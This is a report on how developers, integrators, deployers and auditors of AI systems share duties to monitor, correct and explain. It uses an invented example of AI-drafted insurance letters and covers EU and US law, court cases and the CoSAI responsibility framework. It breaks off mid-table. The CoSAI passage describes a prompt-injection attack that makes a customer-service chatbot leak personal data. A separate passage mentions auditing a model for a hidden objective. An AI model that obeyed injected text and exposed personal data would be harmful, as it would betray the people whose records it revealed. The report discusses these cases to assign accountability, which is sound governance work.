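# Handoffs and shared responsibility among developers, deployers and auditors of a deployed AI system

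## The parties, the system and the three duties

Organisations that use artificial intelligence seldom build all of it themselves. Typically a laboratory trains a model, a software firm turns it into a product, and a bank, hospital or insurer uses the product on its own cases. An outside auditor may then check the result. At each handoff, one organisation transfers a system, or a duty concerning it, to another, and the receiver needs the knowledge that goes with it. But when a decision goes wrong, the organisation responsible for it often cannot see the part of the system that failed.

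*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map which organisations supply, fund and work with one another. It found about 9,700 organisations, linked more like a web than a chain. The search started from 36 large model providers and misses private deals, so the map has little coverage of ordinary firms that only use AI.

### Who is who

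A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, set during training on example data. The system is the model plus whatever a firm adds to make it useful: the system prompt (standing instructions that the software sends to the model before each case), documents that the software looks up and adds to the request, filters, links to other programs, and the screen that staff look at. A firm can change the system substantially without changing the weights. One product name can also cover several model versions over time, where each version is a fixed set of weights.

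The developer trains the model or builds the AI system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside checks on the leading laboratories, counts a company as a developer if it trains models from scratch or significantly extends what an existing model can do. An integrator builds a product on another company's model and supplies it to deployers. The deployer uses the system on real cases under its own authority. An auditor is an outside party that examines the system or the organisations behind it and reports a finding.

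Documents use these terms differently. EU law uses "provider" for what engineers call the developer. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) reserve "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts the model. They call the bank or insurer at the end of the chain the "user", but EU law calls it the deployer. Two firms could therefore sign a contract about "the deployer's duties", each believing that those duties belong to the other.

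A firm can also hold several roles at once. Cen and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which is a research laboratory, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot. A firm's role can change, too. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, treats a deployer that fine-tunes a model (trains it further on examples of its own choosing) as a downstream developer. The same firm might not count as one under the test in *Frontier AI Auditing* if the extra training only taught the model a house style. It seems safer to decide roles task by task for each system. NIST's *Appendix A*, from the US standards institute, takes roughly this approach. It lists tasks and the kinds of people who do them, with system integrators under deployment and auditors under operation and monitoring.

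### Fifty insurers, an invented example

The rest of this report uses an invented example. Fifty insurers each send 2,000 claims letters a month, 100,000 in all. An integrator's product drafts the letters using a laboratory's model. An outside firm audits the arrangement once a year, so the insurers send 1.2 million letters between audits. The laboratory is the developer and the insurers are the deployers. The policyholders who receive the letters had no say in the arrangement. Some letters give policyholders 30 days to appeal when their policies allow 60.

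Something like this arrangement already exists. According to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate CEO Says Bots Write Better Customer Emails Than Humans* (2025), the head of the US insurer Allstate told a Chicago audience that its 15,000 customer service agents used AI to write emails about claims. Fortune (2025) put Allstate's messages to customers at 50,000 a day, so this one real insurer would send as many in two days as the invented fifty do in a month. InvestmentNews' *Our insurance AI is nicer than our agents, Allstate says* reported that OpenAI's GPT models wrote the drafts and claims agents reviewed them. That account goes back to a Wall Street Journal interview. Tangermann's *Allstate Is Demanding We Delete These Quotes by Its Exec* reported that Allstate's media relations team later claimed the Journal's reporting was flawed, so the details deserve some caution.

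### To monitor, to correct, to explain

Once the letters are going out, somebody has to notice when something is wrong (monitor), stop or change the system (correct), and tell the policyholder, a regulator or a court what happened and why (explain).

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring more widely, as any type of measurement of a system in use. The report, written for NIST, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. The workshops gathered opinions rather than measurements, but the participants included model developers, deployers and evaluators, and they were still asking who should monitor, who can act on a finding, and how monitoring differs from an audit. A working distinction is that the firms running a system monitor it as it runs, while an auditor comes in from outside, at intervals,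 to test whether those firms' claims are true.

To monitor the system, a firm has to see its results. To correct a fault, it needs control over the part that caused it. To explain a particular case, it needs a record of that case and enough understanding of the parts to read the record. Reed and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that a party can coherently answer for something only when it has both knowledge and control. It therefore helps to identify who has knowledge of, or control over, each part of the system.

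### What each party can see and change

The table shows what each party can usually see and change when the developer keeps the model's weights private and offers the model as a service, directly or through a cloud company. Contracts can change this arrangement. The auditor's column lists only what the auditor can see, because auditors don't make changes to the system.

| | Developer | Integrator | Deployer | Auditor |
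|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sees and changes | Neither, though it can often choose the model version | Neither | Sees only by agreement |
| Training data | Sees; can change it only by training again | Sees only data it supplied itself | Sees only data it supplied itself | Sees only by agreement |
| System prompt | Sees and changes its own instructions | Sees and changes its own instructions | Sees and changes any instructions it adds | Sees what the firms hand over |
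| Retrieved documents | Usually neither | Sees them; controls how the software searches | Sees and changes its own documents | Sees samples |
| Live inputs | Depends on who hosts the model | Usually sees them pass through | Sees them; can correct the claim file | Sees whatever somebody stored |
| Outcomes for the people affected | Neither, unless a deployer reports them | Sees what deployers report | Sees complaints and appeals; can put a case right | Sees what records and interviews bring out |

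Anyone can download an open-weight model. An integrator that does so holds the weights and can alter them, and the developer can no longer recall the model. A participant in the NIST workshops called such models "impossible to retract".

On training data the gap is wide. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that much of this stays undisclosed, sometimes for fair reasons such as protecting intellectual property. The gap can defeat an investigation. Rao and colleagues recount an exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective: success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. (One team is thin evidence, though the direction is hardly surprising.)

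System prompts are a less obvious blind spot. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in the chain can add its own instructions but can't see anyone else's. When an insurer finds an odd letter, the cause may be the combined effect of three sets of instructions, two of which the insurer has never read.

How much a developer sees of live inputs depends on how the model is hosted. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs several laboratories' models on a service named Bedrock, and AWS's *Data protection* states that the laboratories have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and the replies. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer can also choose zero retention, in which case AWS writes neither requests nor responses to durable storage. For some models, this option is unavailable by default. To use Claude Fable 5, a customer ordinarily has to let AWS keep prompts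 and replies for up to 30 days and let AWS reviewers read them if necessary, but the developer, Anthropic, still does not receive them. A laboratory may therefore have no record of a letter that its model drafted. If the customer chose zero retention and kept no copy, the letter sent to the policyholder may be the only record.

Evidence about the outcomes of a system in use is spread across several parties. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts it into data on how firms integrate and use the model, data on how people use the application, and data on impacts and incidents. In the insurers' case, roughly, the laboratory or its host would hold the first kind, the integrator the second, and the insurers and their customers the third. Developers and deployers each watch for failures in the operational data they can reach, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026)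 describes it, and they need reports from users, auditors and researchers to learn of failures that data doesn't show.

### Why no party can do all three alone

In the case of the wrong deadline, a policyholder who gives up on day 31 sees no reason to complain, because the letter told her she was too late. If the error appears in one letter in 10,000, the fifty insurers together send ten such letters a month, enough to show a pattern. A single insurer would send one about every five months and, even if it caught every one, would probably treat it as a slip. The integrator could see the pattern if the insurers reported their slips to it. The laboratory has no way to notice the pattern, since on Bedrock it would not see the letters.

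Before the error can be corrected, someone has to find the part at fault. It could be a new model version, a line in the integrator's prompt, an outdated policy booklet in an insurer's library, or two of these together. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research and practitioners' writing, found that the two most frequently reported difficulties were isolating a root cause across components and gaps in organisation and skills, such as fragmented ownership.

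The insurer can stop the letters tomorrow, which is probably its most important power, and it can replace the booklet. But if the fault lies in the model's weights, only the laboratory can remove it, and the change affects every other customer too. *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, Norhashim's report of a discussion among industry, government and academics in Singapore, records the view that developers are often best placed to make systemic changes. That seems right for faults in the model but not for faults in the booklet.

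Faults that arise from combinations are the worst case. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, give the example of a program that reads CVs, which may show no bias on its own but still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking method and cut-off. They conclude that no single party can see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperates. Their evidence, a review of literature and regulation, does not support so strong a conclusion. Firms that truly cooperated could share what they hold with one auditor. But the conclusion holds when firms do not share, and Reed and colleagues give reasons to expect little sharing: suppliers keep knowledge to themselves for commercial reasons, and sometimes a supplier does not realise that it has created a risk.

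The insurer also has to explain why this policyholder read "30 days". It holds the claim file and the letter. The integrator holds the prompt and perhaps a log of which documents the software retrieved, and the laboratory knows what changed between model versions. An honest explanation may need all of this information.

Adding an auditor does not solve this problem. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) argues that having many contributors to one product hinders end-to-end auditing, and *Frontier AI Auditing* holds that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model. That standard is too strict for the claims letters. An auditor can find wrong deadlines by comparing 500 letters with 500 policies, without examining the model's weights. But that comparison alone does not show why the deadlines are wrong or whether next month's letters will be right.

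### How this differs from handing over ordinary software

Software firms usually hand over products with manuals, source code and release notes. Much of that practice also works for AI systems, but it relies on somebody having written the rules down. If a conventional letter-writing program prints the wrong deadline, a programmer can look for the line that sets it. A model's weights contain no such line, because training adjusted a vast number of values until the outputs resembled the examples. The deadline in a letter depends on very many of those values acting together on the prompt and the documents, so the receiver cannot tell what the model will do by reading the file, even with all of it in hand.

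The system's behaviour also varies between runs. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next fragments of text, and the software typically picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same claim file can produce two different letters. If a certain file yields the wrong deadline one time in a hundred, the insurer would need to run that file about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. A successful demonstration on the day of the handoff is therefore weak evidence that the system is free of such faults.

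The supplier can also change the model afterwards. All hosted software changes on the supplier's timetable, but a programmer can list which rules changed, whereas the effects of new weights are found mostly through testing. Participants in the NIST workshops described the strain of keeping up with rapid vendor releases. Sharma and Molamohammadi find the same problem in hiring, where components keep changing but the rules are written for a system that an auditor can check once a year. A new model can also change what records exist. AWS retains no content for Claude Opus 4.8, so a firm that moves from it to Claude Fable 5 will ordinarily also change who holds its prompts and for how long.

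When people hand over work, the person leaving can often fill gaps in the paperwork. If a claims handler leaves, her successor can phone her and ask why her letter told a customer 30 days. She may misremember, but she was there. If an AI system drafted the letter, it is still running and will answer any question immediately and fluently, but the insurer cannot rely on its answers in the same way. Reed and colleagues consider treating such systems like staff and draw back, partly because reliable information about how and why the AI reached a decision is not available.

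## What law and courts assign to each party

An AI system cannot pay compensation or appear before a regulator, so the law has to make one or more of the organisations behind it responsible. The European Union has a statute that assigns duties in advance, according to each organisation's role. The United States has no equivalent national statute. A few states have passed narrower laws, and courts apply much older rules on negligence, discrimination and defective products.

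### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes two ways a system can fall into that class. It can be part of a product already subject to outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or it can have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment, education and law enforcement. For insurance, the list covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, according to the law-firm note Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

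The provider has the heavier obligations. Article 16 makes it responsible for meeting the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, an unofficial copy of the article, also lists a conformity assessment (a formal check against those requirements) before the system goes on the market, registration, and corrective action when something is wrong.

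Article 26 gives the deployer duties that only the firm running the system can carry out. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, whose wording predates the amendments of July 2026, requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, check the input data it controls, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor the system and keep its logs. The deployer must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III helps make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

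Insurers would probably get a lighter version of the monitoring duty. The AI Act treats a financial institution as having met this duty if it follows the internal governance rules in EU financial law. An insurer could therefore meet the duty with procedures that were not written for language models.

A firm can be a deployer without operating the software itself. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a law firm's reading of the European Commission's transparency guidelines, a deployer is whoever is responsible for the decision to use the system and for how it is used. A company that hires an advertising agency and lets the agency decide whether to use AI is not a deployer, but it probably is one if it selects the tools or directs their use. An insurer that outsources its letters to a claims-handling firm could be a deployer or not, depending on how much direction it gives that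 firm.

### How a deployer or integrator becomes the provider

Roles can move after the sale. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which has the amended text, lists three events that make a deployer, integrator or other third party the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
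- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is "substantial" if the original conformity assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose the provider had assessed. A provider can therefore keep many later updates from counting as substantial by planning for them in the first assessment. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice because it determines who will bear the cost of reassessment later.

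His example is a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds in attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. It is unclear whether the retailer has done so if it only lowers the shortlist cut-off using the vendor's settings, although this could also affect who gets an interview. It is also unclear whether replacing the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version counts as a substantial modification by the vendor.

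Article 25 is poorly suited to faults that arise between systems. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery and two others, from different vendors, use that score to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its program within a plan declared in advance, so the update probably doesn't count as a substantial modification. The other two programs may then receive scores outside the range on which their vendors tested them. Patients could face a new risk even though nobody has made a change that triggers a reassessment.

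Once a new provider takes over, the original one stops being the provider of that specific system but still has to help the new one. The July 2026 amendments state that this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might therefore leave the new provider without the knowledge it needs to carry out its duties.

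Another paragraph of Article 25 may reduce the problem. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models, tools or components to set out in writing what information and assistance the suppliers will give. That paragraph has no equivalent opt-out, but Schnurr finds it unclear whether a supplier that has forbidden high-risk use would still owe help under it. He also finds no direct duty on a firm that modifies a system to tell the original provider, so the original provider may never learn that its help is needed.

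### Where model developers and integrators fit

A developer that only sells access to a general-purpose model is usually not the provider of a high-risk system. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, notes that the EU AI Act distinguishes such a model from the AI system built around it. The Act gives model developers a separate, shorter set of duties. They must maintain technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

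Developers of the most capable models, which the EU AI Act classes as posing "systemic risk", have extra duties, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to meet them. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's rules on who does what. Under these rules, a developer has to assign responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. All four responsibilities sit within the developer's own organisation, so assigning them does not settle what the developer owes an integrator or an insurer.

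Both regimes affect the integrator, which is normally the provider of the finished system and a customer of the model's provider. If the system is high-risk, the integrator must meet every obligation in Article 16, including requirements that depend on a model it did not train. Its written agreement with the model's provider matters most for those requirements.

Retuning a model can change who is legally responsible for it. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a firm that significantly changes a general-purpose model as the provider of the modified model, and they suggest a threshold of one-third of the computing power used to train the original. Few integrators would come near that. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that when an integrator makes smaller changes, the original developer remains responsible for compliance unless the modified model goes on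 the market under the integrator's own name. Orrick sees a gap in this arrangement because retuning can introduce different biases and risks, and possibly nobody has to update the model's documentation to reflect them.

### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, including Articles 16, 25 and 26. The dates below come from Legal 500.

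| Date | What starts to apply | Who is mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | Model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine model developers | Providers, deployers and model developers |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images; end of the grace period for marking generated content | Mostly providers |
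| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Providers, including product manufacturers, and deployers |

The Omnibus set fixed dates that do not depend on technical standards being ready. Many older systems will still be exempt, because a high-risk system already on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A firm that launches a system in November 2027 and makes no significant design changes could stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

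The transparency duties do little to help the policyholder who was given the wrong deadline. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*, the provider of a system that generates text must mark the output in a machine-readable form, with an exception for standard editing help. Deployers must label deepfakes and certain text published to inform the public, but a private letter about a claim is neither. The insurers must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but the Act currently requires very little of them regarding these letters. Insurance, consumer and data protection law still apply.

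### The fifty insurers under Article 25

Suppose the high-risk rules already apply, the integrator fine-tunes the laboratory's model on old claims letters, and one of the fifty insurers puts its own name on the product.

If the product only drafts claims letters, it is probably not high-risk, because Annex III's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing. Rebranding matters under Article 25 only when the system is already high-risk, and so does a substantial modification. The laboratory therefore remains the provider of the model, the integrator remains the provider of the system, and all fifty insurers remain deployers. (An insurer that had commissioned the product from scratch might be a provider anyway, because the Act's general definition covers a firm that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name.)

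The answer changes if the product also scores applicants for health insurance and helps set their premiums. It is then high-risk, and the integrator is its provider. If the retuning is a substantial modification, the integrator must have the system assessed again, but it remains the provider for forty-nine of the insurers. The fiftieth insurer replaces the integrator as provider of the version that bears the insurer's name. The integrator must give that insurer documentation, warnings about known faults and access for testing.

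By rebranding the system, the insurer has taken on Article 16 duties for a model whose weights it has never seen. A marketing department could cause this without consulting compliance. The own-brand rule allows a contract to allocate the obligations differently, so before rebranding, the insurer should agree with the integrator that the integrator keeps them.

An insurer could also become a provider through the way its staff use a tool. If underwriters (the employees who decide whom to insure and at what price) deliberately turn the letter-writing tool into a system for scoring health applicants, the insurer has changed the tool's purpose and becomes the provider. They might instead use it only to summarise medical reports before pricing a policy by hand. Schnurr discusses a similar case, in which a personnel department uses a general assistant to summarise CVs, and finds it unclear whether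 this makes the deployer a provider. He warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. The difficulty is real, even though his paper belongs to a series supported by companies with an interest in the answer, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

### Colorado and the frontier-developer laws

Colorado came closest to a general American law for both developers and deployers, but then withdrew most of it. Its 2024 Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Morrison Foerster (2026), a law firm, reports that the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, so the earlier Act never will. According to LawFuel, a court had already suspended enforcement of the 2024 Act after xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued.

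According to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026), the replacement law removes the duty of care on both developers and deployers to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It also removes deployers' duties to run risk management programmes, carry out impact assessments and report discrimination to the state's Attorney General.

Colorado's narrower replacement for its AI Act mostly requires developers and deployers to pass on information when automated tools "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. Developers must give deployers technical documentation, according to a summary by the compliance vendor Tech Jack Solutions (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that deployers must explain adverse outcomes to consumers, that both parties must keep compliance records for at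 least three years, and that penalties run up to $20,000 per violation. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that xAI's challenge could delay it.

A letter that only reports a decision already made may fall outside this law. The insurer's position would be different if the software had recommended refusing the claim.

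Other states have focused on developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. Both laws mainly address catastrophic risks and place few duties on a business that only uses a model, so they don't help much with a wrong appeal deadline.

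### What courts have decided

The decision closest to the wrong-deadline letter is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It rejected what it took to be the airline's argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, because the chatbot was part of a website for which the airline was responsible.

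An insurer that sends a letter with the wrong deadline seems to be in much the same position as Air Canada. But the tribunal in that case handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. No supplier of the chatbot was a party, so the tribunal did not decide whether the airline could have recovered the money from one. The tribunal also based its finding on a failure to take reasonable care, and Air Canada had offered little evidence about its chatbot. A deployer with good records of its testing might do better. Reed and colleagues argue more generally that legal responsibility for a failed machine depends on what the user could foresee and what precautions the user took.

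*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the vendor's liability. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting or advancing candidates. She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over.

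Both rulings came early in the case, and neither found that the software discriminates. The agency theory depends on employment statutes that define an employer to include its agents, and it does not relieve the employers of responsibility. The reasoning is still relevant to the integrator. The argument for treating a vendor as the insurer's agent is weaker if its software drafts a letter for a claims handler to check than if the software refuses the claim, because drafting the letter does much less of the insurer's own work.

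In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long exchanges with chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design. The judge kept Google in the case partly because the complaint alleged that it was a component maker that had helped integrate its technology into the app. The parties disclosed a settlement in January 2026.

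No court therefore decided whether the app was defective or whether Google was liable. The ruling came at a stage when the judge had to assume that the allegations were true. Google's connection with Character.AI was also unusually close. The founders had worked at Google, which later licensed the company's technology and rehired them. A laboratory that sells the same model to thousands of customers through a cloud service could argue that it had no comparable part in any one product. Still, the ruling makes it harder for a supplier to assume that it will be dismissed from a case at the start, which gives claimants some advantage even without a final judgment.

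### Who should carry the duties

One argument for giving developers more responsibility is based on what they know and can change. Reed and colleagues, whose work was funded by Microsoft, want regulators to include developers and integrators in their rules because these parties hold so much of the knowledge and control. Another argument is based on scale. If fifty insurers use the same model, a laboratory that repairs it once protects all their customers, whereas the insurers would repeat much of the same work if each tested it.

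BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* argues that each company's duties should follow its role, which in practice gives deployers many of them. Deployers decide how to use the system, review its outputs, arrange human oversight and receive complaints. A developer generally cannot see any of this, and BSA says that laws should not hold it responsible for things outside its control. BSA is the trade body for business software companies, so this conclusion suits its members. It is still right about the outdated policy booklet in the insurer's library, which no developer could have found.

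There is less disagreement here than the lobbying suggests. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user as the primary responsible party and add its suppliers according to what each contributed, knew and could prevent. BSA also accepts that developers should be able to describe problems in a model's design and training. The dispute is mostly about what happens when information doesn't reach the party that needs it. If the laboratory knew that its model tended to shorten deadlines and told nobody, a rule that simply holds the deployer responsible would punish the wrong firm, or only one of the firms at fault.

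Putting the first duty on the insurer seems best for the policyholder. She has a contract with the insurer and has probably never heard of the other two firms, and the insurer can correct her appeal date the same day. The insurer should then be able to recover from the integrator or the laboratory when the fault was theirs, which requires a right to their records and a contract that does not waive the claim. Deployers may be slow to ask for either. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner's article published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that many deployers of high-risk systems conclude from the Act's demands that compliance is the vendor's job.

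## Drawing up the responsibility matrix and the contract

Statutes don't assign most of the daily work, such as comparing this month's claims letters with the policies behind them or approving a new model version. Firms usually assign these tasks in a responsibility matrix, a table that shows who is responsible for doing each task, who is accountable for it, who is consulted and who is informed. Managers often call it a RACI chart, after the initials of those four roles. Different parties can be responsible and accountable for the same task. For example, a claims handler checks a letter, but the insurer is accountable for the check.

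### Five layers and eight roles

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, approved in May 2026, is a ready-made starting point. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, and extends a practice from cloud computing in which the cloud company is responsible for its data centres and the customer for what it runs there.

A firm using the framework first splits its system into components and places each one in a layer. The table lists the five layers, the eight roles CoSAI attaches to them, and a plausible holder of each role in the claims-letter example.

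| Layer | What it covers | CoSAI's roles | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Rules for use, staff training, compliance | System governance; system users | The insurer's compliance team; its claims handlers |
| Information | The data that the system uses | Data provider | The insurer, for claim files and policy booklets |
| Application | The product that staff work with | Application developer; provider of agent software | The integrator |
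| Platform | Computing power and the service that runs the model | Platform provider; model serving | A cloud company |
| Model | Training, testing and documenting the model | Model provider | The laboratory |

Next, the firm records whether the customer gets each component as a finished application, a platform to build on, or bare computing infrastructure. The customer's share of the work grows in that order. The claims-letter product fits two of these descriptions, because the insurers buy a finished application and the integrator builds it on a platform.

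For a finished application, CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for the documents that the software retrieves. For a platform, it marks this responsibility as "Shared". Neither assignment suits the outdated policy booklet, because only the insurer knows that the terms have changed. It would be better to make the insurer accountable for what the booklets say and the integrator accountable for the software that searches them.

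Finally, the firm names the party accountable for each component. Under CoSAI's framework, there should be exactly one, though others may do or support the work. The framework has no role for an outside auditor. That seems right for the running of the system, since an auditor accountable for any of these tasks would later have to audit its own work.

### A chatbot that leaks personal data

CoSAI's main example is a customer-service chatbot connected to a database. An attacker sends text that the model treats as an instruction, a technique known as prompt injection. The chatbot's safeguards fail, and it reveals other people's personal data.

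CoSAI divides responsibility for this failure among four parties. The model provider is responsible for how vulnerable the model is to such attacks and for documenting that weakness. The platform provider is responsible for keeping customers' systems separate, which limits how far the damage spreads. The application developer is responsible for checking inputs and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from personal data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying its data, deciding which data the chatbot may reach, and having a procedure for incidents.

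Without such a division of responsibility, CoSAI expects the model provider to blame the configuration, the cloud company to blame its customer, and the application team to blame the model. The division lets each firm start repairing its own controls before anyone has decided who was most at fault. CoSAI says that clear accountability "eliminates finger-pointing", but it reports no measurements from firms that have tried the framework.

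The example also leaves a gap if the deployer correctly classifies a database table as personal data but never tells the application developer. Each could claim to have done its part, because the deployer classified the data and the developer restricted everything it knew to be sensitive. The matrix needs a separate row for passing the classification on, with one firm answerable for it.

### Testing the one-party rule

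The argument for naming one party is older than AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson has long written about the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) warns that if everyone is responsible, probably no one will act. He would appoint overseers in advance whose specific job is to watch how the organisation works and correct its structure. If they neglect that job and a disaster follows, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many other people contributed.

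Thompson's cases involve officials and executives, but the same thing could easily happen with the claims letters. The integrator may assume that the insurers compare deadlines with policies, while each insurer assumes that the integrator tested for this. The overseers he describes need both knowledge and independence, and he admits that these conflict, because people learn most about an organisation from friends inside it. His emphasis on individuals also suggests that the matrix should name a post as well as a firm, since an urgent message addressed to "the insurer" may not reach anyone who can act.

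Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the many-hands problem to software in 1996. She described three further barriers to accountability: treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and letting firms own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, returns to all four barriers and argues that machine learning adds new difficulties to them.

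Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, explain why it is harder to name one responsible party when the work is split among separate firms. Typically, no firm controls the whole chain. Each knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms those deal with, but little beyond that. They call this limit the "accountability horizon". If a regulator or a contract picks the wrong firm, that firm may be unable to correct the problem, while the firm that could correct it faces no pressure to do so. They acknowledge that they propose no concrete remedy.

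Some failures also have no single faulty component. Suppose an insurer's booklet gives a general appeal period of 30 days on page 2 and a 60-day period for certain policies on page 9. The old model version used both pages. Because the integrator's prompt calls for brevity, the new version tends to stop at the first figure. The booklet is accurate, the prompt worked for a year, and the new version passed the laboratory's tests. Every accountable party has done its job, but a letter about one of the 60-day policies can still give the wrong deadline. Reed and colleagues note that this kind of risk may not appear until the deployer uses the system.

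The party named as accountable may also lack the power to act. For example, CoSAI's tables make the model provider accountable for fine-tuning and the application developer responsible for doing it. If the developer fine-tunes the model on old claims letters, the provider would be accountable for training examples it may never have seen.

Individual staff can end up in the same position. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that blame for an automated system's failure often falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Early headlines blamed human error for the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a key tank, so operators inferred it from another reading. That reading misled them, and they shut off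 pumps that should have kept running.

A claims handler who approves drafts could be similarly exposed. Checking 2,000 letters a month at three minutes each takes 100 hours. If her screen shows the draft but not the policy, she can correct the spelling but can't tell whether a deadline is wrong. Her approval would then do little for the policyholder and would mainly let the firms blame her for errors.

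Elish's evidence is a handful of prominent accidents, including one in which the operators escaped blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the press reported it. Wrong deadlines would also come to light slowly, so the handler might escape blame too, but it would be unwise to design the work on that assumption.

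CoSAI does not always follow its rule. For highly autonomous agents, it makes the agent software provider and the application developer share accountability. Its evidence list also names two accountable parties for three of the five layers.

Assigning one accountable party per row seems sound for tasks but not for outcomes. No single firm can guarantee that every deadline will be right, but one firm can compare a sample of letters with the policies each month. A matrix can therefore keep one accountable party per row if it includes a row for testing the components together and if the accountable party obtains any power it lacks, usually by contract. Who pays for the harm is a separate question, and several firms may share the cost.

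### A matrix for the claims letters

This matrix is for one of the fifty insurers. The last column shows who can in practice carry out or change the task. "Gap" marks the rows where some of that ability lies outside the accountable firm.

| Task | Answers for it | Does it | Advises | Hears about it | Has control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the policy booklets up to date | Insurer | Policy staff | Insurer's lawyers | Integrator | Insurer |
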